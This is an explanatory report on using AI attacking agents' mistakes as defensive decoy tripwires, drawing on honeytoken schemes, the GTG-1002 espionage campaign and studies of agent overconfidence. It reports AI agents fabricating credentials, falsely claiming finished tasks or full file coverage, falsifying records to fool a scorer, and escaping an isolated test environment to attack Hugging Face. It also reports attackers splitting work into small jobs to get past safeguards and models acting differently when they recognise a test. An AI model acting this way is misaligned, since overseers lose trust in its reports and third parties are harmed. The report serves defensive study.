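# Using AI attackers' overconfidence and fabricated findings as a defensive tripwire

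## What a tripwire is and how an agent's mistaken confidence could set one off

Cyber deception is the practice of planting fake assets, called decoys, in a computer system for intruders to find. A decoy can be anything from a whole server to a single password. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces the practice back to at least the 1980s. For most of that time it has been optional. Zeltser (2026) wrote in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* that he had not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy require it, and that AI is the likely cause of its current revival. In September 2026, Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, reported in a post titled *CISA's new decoy guidance* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had published advice on using them.

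An attacking agent is a new sort of intruder, a language model with tools that plans and carries out a break-in with little human direction. It may report that a failed break-in succeeded, or claim a password it never obtained, as Anthropic's model Claude did in an espionage campaign that the company described in 2025. It may also fall for decoys. Whether a defender can use these mistakes to detect an attack depends on how a decoy raises an alarm and which mistakes show up on a machine the defender can watch.

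### Honeypots, honeytokens and honeywords

A honeypot is a decoy system or service with no legitimate use. In a paper published by Symantec (2003), the security researcher Lance Spitzner applied the same idea to data. He called a fake record or file a honeytoken, a word Augusto Paes de Barros had coined that year. Spitzner's example is a hospital that adds a patient named John F. Kennedy to its database. Hundreds of staff may open patient records for good reasons, so improper look-ups are hard to pick out. But nobody has a good reason to open this record, because there is no such patient.

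Honeytokens can sit on live systems among real data. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) used language models to write seven kinds of decoy material, including invoices, log files, database entries and configuration files. A canary credential is a honeytoken made to look like a real password or key, and trying to use it alerts the defender.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes a scheme for storing fake passwords alongside each user's real one. A website normally stores a hash of each user's password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file can still guess passwords, hash the guesses, look for matches, and then log in as the user undetected. Under the scheme, the site stores, say, 20 hashes for each user. One is the hash of the real password, and the other 19 are hashes of invented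 passwords, called honeywords. The site has no record of which hash is real. A separate, well-defended machine, the "honeychecker", stores only the position of each user's real hash in the list.

At login, the site finds which of the 20 entries matches the typed password and sends that entry's position to the honeychecker. If the position is correct, the user gets in. Any other position means somebody has typed a password that exists only in the stolen file, so the honeychecker raises an alarm. If the password matches none of the 20, the site rejects it as an ordinary wrong password.

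A thief who has cracked all 20 entries then has at best a 5% chance of picking the real one, provided the fakes look as plausible as the original. Some may not, as Juels and Rivest show by asking which of "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz" a person is likely to have chosen. Reti and colleagues found that a guesser could tell real passwords from fakes about 15% of the time when a language model wrote the honeywords, against 29% for the original methods. Even poor fakes have some value against a thief who wants many accounts. If each stolen account carries only a 25% chance of an alarm, a thief who tries ten has a 94% chance of setting off at least one, assuming the chances are independent.

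The scheme also has to avoid raising an alarm when an honest user mistypes a password. Juels and Rivest suggest making the last three digits of the passwords in a list differ by multiples of a small prime number such as 13, so that getting one digit wrong or swapping two neighbouring digits cannot turn the real password into a fake one.

### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an attacking agent has got into a company's file server and wants the password to the customer database. It could go wrong in three ways, and in each case it may still report that it has the database.

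An agent could misjudge its own success. Suppose it finds a password in a settings file and tries it. The password is fake, and the server opens a connection but drops it before any query runs. The agent marks the task as done and puts the chance that it controls the database at 95%. It had relevant evidence but read too much into it. This is called miscalibration. An agent is well calibrated when its confidence matches its record, so about 80% of the statements it calls 80% likely turn out to be true. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds that record.

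The agent could invent the finding. It never opens the settings file, yet its report lists a database user name and password that exist nowhere in the company. The model made these up without any input from the defender. Researchers call this confabulation.

The agent could also believe planted evidence, such as a fake password that the defender has left in a settings file, and use it. The agent's judgement may still be sound. If nine in ten passwords in such files are real, then 90% confidence in this one is well calibrated, but using it still sets off the tripwire. A careful human intruder might do the same.

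We can therefore learn rather little about the others from experiments on one of these faults. A high rate of agents taking bait is not yet evidence of overconfidence, and a defender can't tell whether agents would touch a decoy from a benchmark on which they overrate their own work. Overconfidence could plausibly make agents more likely to take bait, though, by affecting their decision to act. Suppose that getting caught would hurt an attacker nine times as much as a working password would help. Using a doubtful password is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is real exceeds 90%. An agent that should be 70% sure but is 95% sure will use the password when it should have stopped, and will set off the alarm if the password is a decoy.

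By the same arithmetic, overconfidence would make no difference to an attacker with nothing to lose from detection, such as one working from a rented machine it can throw away. That attacker does well to try every password it finds anyway.

### From a belief to a line in a log

A tripwire is a decoy used for detection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the word this way in its call for evidence, which ITPro reported in *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*. An agent's mistake can set one off only if the agent treats something false as true and acts on it, and the action leaves a trace that the defender can log.

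In an example from Spitzner's paper, the defender plants an email in the finance chief's mailbox that appears to come from the help desk and contains a login for a financial database, which is really a honeypot. The trap records nothing when an intruder reads the email, even if the intruder believes it. The defender detects the intruder only when they connect to the server. If the intruder then enters that login, the defender also learns whose mailbox was compromised, because each executive's decoy email can carry a different one. The NCSC would call the email a breadcrumb, an item that leads an intruder to a tripwire.

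A false claim of success does not by itself set off a tripwire, because the agent reports it to its operator, on the operator's machine, where the victim cannot read it. The company that hosts the model may be able to read it, as Anthropic could. If the agent tries to log in with an invented password, the attempt leaves a trace, but a weak one, since the password matches nothing the defender planted. In the honeyword scheme it would count as an ordinary wrong password, one of many on any busy system. A fake account with a name that intruders are likely to guess would catch some of these attempts, but only by luck.

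Believing planted evidence is the fault best suited to a tripwire, because the defender chose the evidence and knows which action to watch for. Attackers can act on such evidence quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes placing canary cloud credentials in files on a small fleet of honeypots. Over six days in August and September 2026, one operator took 53 of them and tried to use each on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. Every use of a canary credential triggers an alert. According to Grafana Labs, a software company that uses such tokens on its own systems, the alert includes the time, the IP address and the host name.

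The operator in that case was running a script, which tried whatever it found and could not be overconfident. The alarm depends only on the action, so a defender cannot tell from an alert whether the intruder was a person, a script or a language model, or what the intruder believed. The defender can use the alarm without knowing this, but researchers who want to show that overconfidence played a part need another record, such as the agent's written reasoning or its stated odds.

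### Detecting, delaying and diverting

Decoys have uses besides detection, and success in one use is easy to mistake for success in another. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, lists "detecting, deflecting, and analyzing" attacks. Bridges and colleagues describe some honeypots that occupy an attacker's time, others that help defenders discover a breach sooner (which they call canaries), and others for studying attackers' methods.

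The fake database password can detect, delay or divert an intruder. If using it triggers an alert, the decoy has detected the intruder, even if the agent recognises the trap a second later. If the password opens a fake database with thousands of dull tables, and the agent spends an hour reading them, the decoy has delayed it. If the agent copies a fake customer list, reports success and leaves, the decoy has diverted it from the real list. An overclaiming agent may be especially easy to divert because it stops as soon as it thinks it has succeeded. But unless someone reads a log of activity in the fake database, the company never learns of the intrusion.

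Honeypots can delay even attackers who never touch one. Bridges and colleagues point out that the mere possibility of a honeypot gives attackers a reason to check each target before they use a valuable technique on it. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that, after trials with 121 organisations, the NCSC said some research suggests attackers are less confident when they think deception is in use, yet only 10% of organisations announce that they use it. An announcement might well slow attackers down, but it might also teach them to avoid the decoys, which would then raise fewer alarms.

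### How many of the alarms are real

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, and people stop acting on alarms that are nearly always false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical small site whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, because harmless records vastly outnumber those from intrusions.

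The same sum works for decoys. Say a company sees a million legitimate sessions and 10 attacking ones, and that a trap catches 80% of attackers. That gives 8 true alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how often legitimate sessions touch the trap:

| Legitimate sessions that touch the trap | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, if the trap catches 80% of attackers | The same, if it catches 40% |
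|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 7% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 44% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 89% | 80% |

With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, the defender has to investigate 108 alarms to find 8 intruders, but lowering the rate to one in a million reduces the number of alarms to 9, of which 8 are real.

The last column bears directly on AI attackers. In the bottom row, halving the share of intruders who trigger the trap, from 80% to 40%, barely changes how far the defender can trust an alarm. An agent's gullibility determines how many intruders the trap misses. Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends mostly on how often innocent activity sets it off, and so on where the defender puts the decoy.

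Axelsson doubted that detectors built on rules about bad behaviour could reach one false alarm in 100,000 while still catching most attacks. A decoy has a better chance because ordinary work never requires using it. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, written for Tracebit, Cox (2025) explained the logic of a canary as "no-one should have read it". On a mailing list for honeypot users, Spitzner contrasted 5,000 alerts a day from ordinary detection with perhaps 5 or 10 from a honeypot in the same place, though he meant these numbers as an illustration, not a measurement.

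Harmless activity sometimes sets off a tripwire. Spitzner's paper allows for the "confused employee" who opens the wrong file. Miessler, in *Implementing Honeytokens, Honeynets, and Honeytraps With Zero Budget*, warns that a company's own security testing is likely to be one of the main sources of traffic to its traps. This traffic tends to come from a few known machines, so the defender can filter it out, but an intruder who takes over one of those machines then goes undetected.

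AI has added a less predictable source of false alarms. In July 2026 the security company Sophos described harmless coding assistants setting off rules written to catch intruders. When a command fails, an assistant tries another tool, and then another, much as a human attacker does. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that defenders can now infer less from a suspicious action, since benign agents, hijacked agents and attackers' agents can all produce it. The Sophos rules concern behaviour, and neither account shows a coding assistant touching a decoy. Still, an assistant that searches a project for any working password could find a planted one, and would use it for the same reason an attacker would.

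### What a case has to show

Four questions decide whether an agent's mistakes can serve as a dependable alarm, and a single experiment rarely answers all of them.

A tripwire's usefulness depends on the share of intrusions in which the agent falls for a decoy, which can differ a good deal from the share of quiz questions on which a model picks the decoy. More decoys help, up to a point. If an agent's choices were independent and it fell for any one decoy half the time, it would fall for at least one of three about 88% of the time. The choices probably aren't independent, because an agent that suspects one decoy has reason to suspect the next.

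An agent's mistake can set off a tripwire only if it leads to an action the defender can see, such as a login with a planted password. A false sentence in the agent's report doesn't set one off, because the defender can't see it.

An experiment with only attackers cannot show whether innocent users keep away from a tripwire, however many attackers it catches. In the worked example, it could provide an estimate for the 80% but not for the one in 10,000. Field evidence is also thin. The NCSC found that most organisations in its trials saw value in deception, but that measures of actual outcomes were lacking.

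The fault may not last once models improve and attackers know about the trick. Cox asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 to help choose targets in a cloud environment, then asked again with a reminder that one of them might be a honeypot, and the model reversed its advice. This was one informal trial of one model in 2025, but an attacker could add the same reminder to a prompt in a single sentence.

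## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, where Claude overstated its findings

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest account. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also gave its operators false information during the campaign, so this is a case of an attacking agent overclaiming in a real operation rather than a test.

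### How the attackers divided the work

The attackers built a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, instructions and a control loop. The harness split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked harmless by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing.

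Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, according to Anthropic's public summary of the report. They approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen credentials to get deeper into a network, and decided which data to take.

The human operators' reviews were short. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude spent two to six hours getting data out of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review.

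### What Claude got wrong

Anthropic writes that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work and reporting critical discoveries that turned out to be public information. In its public summary, Anthropic uses milder wording, writing that Claude "occasionally" hallucinated credentials or passed off public information as secret. Anthropic published no transcripts and no count or rate of false claims, so readers can't tell how often Claude overstated its findings.

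It is also unclear whether Claude invented findings or misjudged real ones. When it took a public document for a secret, it overrated a real finding. But Claude may have made up the credentials that didn't work, or they may have been real but expired or meant for a different system. They could even have been decoys, which wouldn't give access to anything of value either. The word "hallucinated" in the summary suggests invention, and Anthropic doesn't mention decoys at any target, so the decoy explanation is speculation.

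Anthropic describes Claude trying stolen credentials across the systems it had found and working out, without human direction, which ones gave access to what. Claude ought to have known which credentials worked, so its overstated claims about them are puzzling. Perhaps it made some of the claims before testing, misread a failed test, or reported a test it never ran. The difference matters to a defender because the victim's log contains a failed login only if Claude actually tried the password.

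### Where a false claim would leave a trace

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. The last two columns below are an inference from its description of each phase.

| Phase | What Claude did | Possible false claim | What the victim could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little, since people chose | None | Nothing |
| 2. Scouting | Mapped networks and services | An ordinary server is a valuable database | The scanning, which looks the same whether or not Claude's conclusion is right |
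| 3. Finding weaknesses | Wrote and tested attack code | A weakness exists where there is none | A failed attack, if Claude tries one |
| 4. Collecting credentials | Gathered credentials and tried them on internal systems | A password works when it doesn't | A failed login, if anybody tries the password |
| 5. Taking data | Queried databases and sorted the results by intelligence value | Public information is secret | The query, but not the rating |
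| 6. Writing up | Kept files on credentials, systems and methods | Any of the above | Nothing, until somebody acts on the files |

Of Anthropic's two examples, then, only the bad credentials could have reached a victim's logs, and only as ordinary failed logins.

A planted credential would have had a better chance of working in phase 4. Claude was extracting credentials from configuration files and testing them widely, so it would probably have found a fake one and tried it, though out of thoroughness rather than overconfidence.

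The files from phase 6 could also produce a delayed trace. Anthropic found signs that the attackers handed their access to other teams after the first intrusion met its goals. If Claude's notes listed a password that didn't work, one of those teams might try it days later from a different machine, and the victim would have little reason to connect that login attempt with the original break-in.

Anthropic says the false findings forced the attackers into "careful validation of all claimed results". It doesn't describe the checks, and an operator who spends ten minutes on four hours of work can't have repeated much of it. The victim can't see some checks, such as a web search to find out whether a "secret" document is public. But the obvious way to check a password is to log in with it, which the victim can see. Attackers who distrust their agent could therefore set off a tripwire while checking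 its work, even if the agent never touched the decoy.

Anthropic attributes its detection of the campaign to the sustained nature of the attack, and it learned of the false findings only during the investigation that followed. Anthropic notified the affected organisations, but it doesn't say whether any of them had already noticed the intruder, or how.

### Doubts about the report

Several security researchers doubted that Claude had done so much alone. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", as heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can".

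According to heise, Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruder. CyberScoop reports that he also criticised Anthropic for a lack of transparency.

The 80 to 90% figure is open to question. Anthropic derived it from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. These are good evidence that a machine entered most of the commands, but weaker evidence about who made the important decisions, since an operator's two-minute approval may matter more than a thousand automated scans. Anthropic also corrected its public summary the day after publication, changing the peak from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

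The intrusions of 2026 have made doubts about what agents can do less credible. But Beaumont's objection is still reasonable, because the report contains no indicators that outsiders could use to check its claims.

The claim about false findings rests on the same private records as the claim about autonomy, so anyone who rejects the 80 to 90% figure for lack of evidence should be equally wary of "frequently". But the claim about false findings is easier to believe, because a company advertising its model would gain little by admitting that the model made things up. Anthropic does, however, present the fault as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which is a reassuring message for it to give. Tentler's scepticism also fits a model that fails and covers it up better than one that runs smoothly. It seems reasonable to accept that the fault occurred and to treat its frequency as unknown.

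If the sceptics were right that people did more of the work, the case for a tripwire based on false claims would be weaker. More human review would have caught more of Claude's fabrications before anyone acted on them, leaving even fewer traces for a victim to find.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

By late 2026 attackers no longer had to build their own harness. ARTEX, an open-source tool for authorised security testing, appeared on GitHub in July, and criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,608 live copies exposed to the internet and described operators who set a goal and left the agents to pursue it. The FBI issued an alert in November. According to Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert*, the bureau traced campaigns back to at least August, and some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim.

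The summary of Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool to speed up their existing work. The summary of Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also emphasizes speed, describing "machine-speed intrusions". Neither mentions fabricated findings or a decoy that raised the alarm, though an omission from a summary is weak evidence. Decoys have caught ARTEX in trials. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched one in all 59 of the company's own test runs.

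ARTEX may also be less prone to false claims than the GTG-1002 harness. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, describes ARTEX's agents as breaking an attack into steps that can be verified. A similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, checks the output of its own commands and adjusts. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) recounts Microsoft's analysis of an intrusion at an internet provider, where attackers using CyberStrikeAI were querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recovered command. The agent set up a relay through another server when direct outbound connections failed, and changed the settings and tried again after a failed probe of a database service.

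An agent that responds to errors in this way should be less likely to report a failure as a success. It also makes more attempts, and the victim can log every one. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes break-ins with more than 270 commands in an hour and treats that volume as a way to spot them. This detection method relies on the agent's persistence and would work just as well if the agent reported all its results honestly.

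The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system ran the entire intrusion. The company's detection system, which uses language models to sort through security data, raised the alarm after linking several suspicious signals. The alarm did not come from a planted decoy, and the company mentions no fabricated findings. The disclosure does refer to separating real damage from "decoy activity", but this seems to mean distracting noise from the attacker.

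Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills when the agents escaped from their isolated environment. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's later timeline of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). A failed action is a false finding only if the agent reports it as a success. Some agents did falsify records of their actions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they did so deliberately to fool an automated scorer, which is deception rather than confabulation.

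These agents were careful with credentials. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI says the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform before sharing the credentials with other agents. If one of the 14 had been a canary credential, that check would probably have triggered an alert a day before the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

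An early, unambiguous alert would have helped, because the intruders spread through Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day. A decoy with very few false alarms is well suited to triggering such alerts. But in this example, the agent's caution would have revealed it, rather than a false claim.

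GTG-1002 shows only that a 2025 model overstated and invented findings during a real espionage campaign, often enough for its maker to call this an obstacle to full autonomy. Nobody has shown that any of the roughly 30 targets noticed these errors or used them to catch the intruder. We also can't tell from this case how common such errors are. Measuring that requires controlled tests where researchers can compare an agent's report with what it actually did.

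## How well agents judge and report their own work

To test how well agents judge and report their own work, researchers have asked agents to estimate their chance of success and have compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents did. The two measures can disagree. An agent might give itself a 30% chance of success when asked, but still write "task complete" in its report.

### Calibration and discrimination

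The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort an agent's attempts into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of attempts that succeeded, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, applies the formula to agent runs:

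ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the total number of runs, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that succeeded, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. The sum runs over all bins.

Suppose an agent tries 100 logins and states its confidence before each one:

| Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0.40 |
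| 60% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 0.35 |

The ECE is (0.6 × 0.40) + (0.4 × 0.35) = 0.38, where zero is perfect. The formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so an underconfident agent can score as badly as an overconfident one. Researchers therefore often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the success rate. In the example, that is 78% minus 40%, or 38 points.

Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The agent in the table scores 0.625.

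An agent can be good at calibration but bad at ranking, or the reverse. If it had said 40% before all 100 logins, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help in choosing which logins to try. If it had said 90% before every success and 80% before every failure, its ranking would be perfect, but its ECE would be 0.52.

The difference between calibration and discrimination matters for decoys. If an attacking agent has a list of passwords, some of them planted, better calibration would make it warier of the whole list, but it needs discrimination to skip the planted ones and use the rest. Uniform overconfidence is also easy to correct, since an attacker who knows that an agent's estimates run 38 points high can subtract 38. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate doesn't change their ranking, and improving the ranking takes new information. Defenders should therefore expect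 poor discrimination to last longer than uniform overconfidence.

Matsnev found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five benchmarks, which covered online shopping, household chores in a text simulation, and tasks on copies of real websites. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate, ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

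In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose fixes average 107 lines across about four files. At several points in each task, a separate agent built on the same model as the repair agent estimated the chance of success. It could read code but not run it. Automated tests then determined whether each fix worked.

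Agents gave estimates before the work began, three times during it, and after it ended. In another version, the reviewing agent was told to look for bugs in the finished fix before giving its estimate. The averages below are accurate to within about a point.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | After | After a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
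| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The agents were overconfident nearly everywhere. Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap between predicted and actual success after the work, predicting 77% and succeeding 22% of the time. AUROC for the agents' estimates after the work was between 0.51 and 0.58, so a high estimate was almost no indication that the fix worked.

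For all three models, estimates made before the attempt told successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, even though the agent had seen less. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success, noting that it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

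Agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, but this was weak evidence of healthy doubt because it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. For Claude, it fell slightly more on the successes.

The bug hunt lowered every estimate, and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on working fixes and 12 points on broken ones, so the hunt lowered its confidence without making it much better at telling the two apart. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's ECE much further, to 0.01, by rescaling its original estimates against the known outcomes. Gemini's estimates dropped by 18 points on broken fixes and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests that their searches found real problems, though neither difference was statistically significant.

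Asking other models for a second opinion would not have helped much. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These reviewers could only read, whereas an intruder can settle many doubts by trying something. But testing a canary credential sets off the alarm, so an intruder who suspects that a password is one also has to judge from reading alone, which these agents did badly.

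### Reports of success on failed tasks

A false success is a report that a task is finished when the state of the system shows it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes on two benchmarks.

The larger one, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no refund. Advani took 9,876 published conversations from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found 1,730 in which the agent had failed. He sorted these failures by searching each closing message for phrases that claim completion or admit failure. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. About 36% of the failures were false successes, 44% were honest admissions of failure, and the rest were unclear.

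The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that it used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked, not to check whether it had.

AppWorld, the other benchmark, covers chores in personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops, so Advani did not have to interpret any prose. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. The rate ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

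The 75.8% is a share of failed runs, not of all runs. It excludes runs that ended without an entry and two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" whenever they stopped and so never really assessed themselves. The models are also old, and the best known is GPT-4o. On tau2-bench, with much newer models, false successes made up only about 6% of all conversations. The full range, 13% to 89%, combines different models doing different tasks, so it can't be used to rank the models.

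In the telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. The simulated customer in the telecoms tasks can independently check the state of the phone service. Advani treats the link between independent checks and fewer false successes as a hypothesis, since he had only one such setting, with just 15 false successes. If it holds, false successes should also be rarer in intrusions where the target clearly shows whether a step worked, as a server does when it accepts or rejects a login.

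### Claims to have read unopened files

An agent may report a false success by mistake because it doesn't know that its action failed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) left less room for honest mistakes by asking agents to review a folder of files and comparing each report with the log of files the agent had opened.

The five jobs were planning work from a software team's backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The agent was asked to explain how it had scoped the review, and nothing in the prompts pressured it to claim success.

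Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on security grounds to do the three jobs involving code, leaving 1,140 runs in total. Smyth and colleagues counted a whole file as read if one line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified what the agent had written about its coverage. The table gives the results overall and for six of the models.

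| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of those, claimed full coverage | Kept quiet about the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| All twelve | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

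Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims full coverage or doesn't mention what was skipped. By that standard, 80.4% of reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, and the rate was above half for every model. When stronger Claude and GPT models skipped something, they were no more likely to disclose it than weaker ones. Grok-4.6 looks honest if one counts only explicit false claims, but mostly because it left out what it skipped without claiming full coverage.

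The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a flaw that a security audit should find. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to split the work among subagents, as the GTG-1002 attackers did, or forbade it. Delegation increased the share of runs that covered every file but did not make the reports more honest. Of the reviews that still missed files, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

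The researchers designed the jobs behind these rates to be long and tedious, after finding that simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. Smyth and colleagues cite some evidence from ordinary use, an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes, though we can't infer from this what share of sessions contained one.

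A likely cause is training that rewards agents for appearing to finish. If a grader sees only the final report, "I reviewed all 40 files" may score better than "I reviewed 31", regardless of how many the agent reviewed. OpenAI similarly explained false claims by its o3 model, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

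So an agent can overclaim without being overconfident. An agent that reports reading a file it never opened hasn't misjudged a probability, because the log of opened files was already in its context.

### Whether the fault is shrinking

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it tested the model. These cards show a steep improvement on one test of how honestly a model summarises a coding session where tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

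The trend seems to have continued with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. But it more often follows instructions to assert something false if it judges the falsehood to be harmless. It also declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

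But Fable 5, which is also in the table above, wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time on Anthropic's test and misleading reports in 75% of its incomplete reviews in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. A model can learn to report failures that it sees without learning to report gaps in its own work. The sessions it had to summarise on Anthropic's test contained the failures, whereas nothing had visibly gone wrong in the file reviews, and the agent had to volunteer that it had skipped something.

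Models may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the improvement reported in the system cards could therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests.

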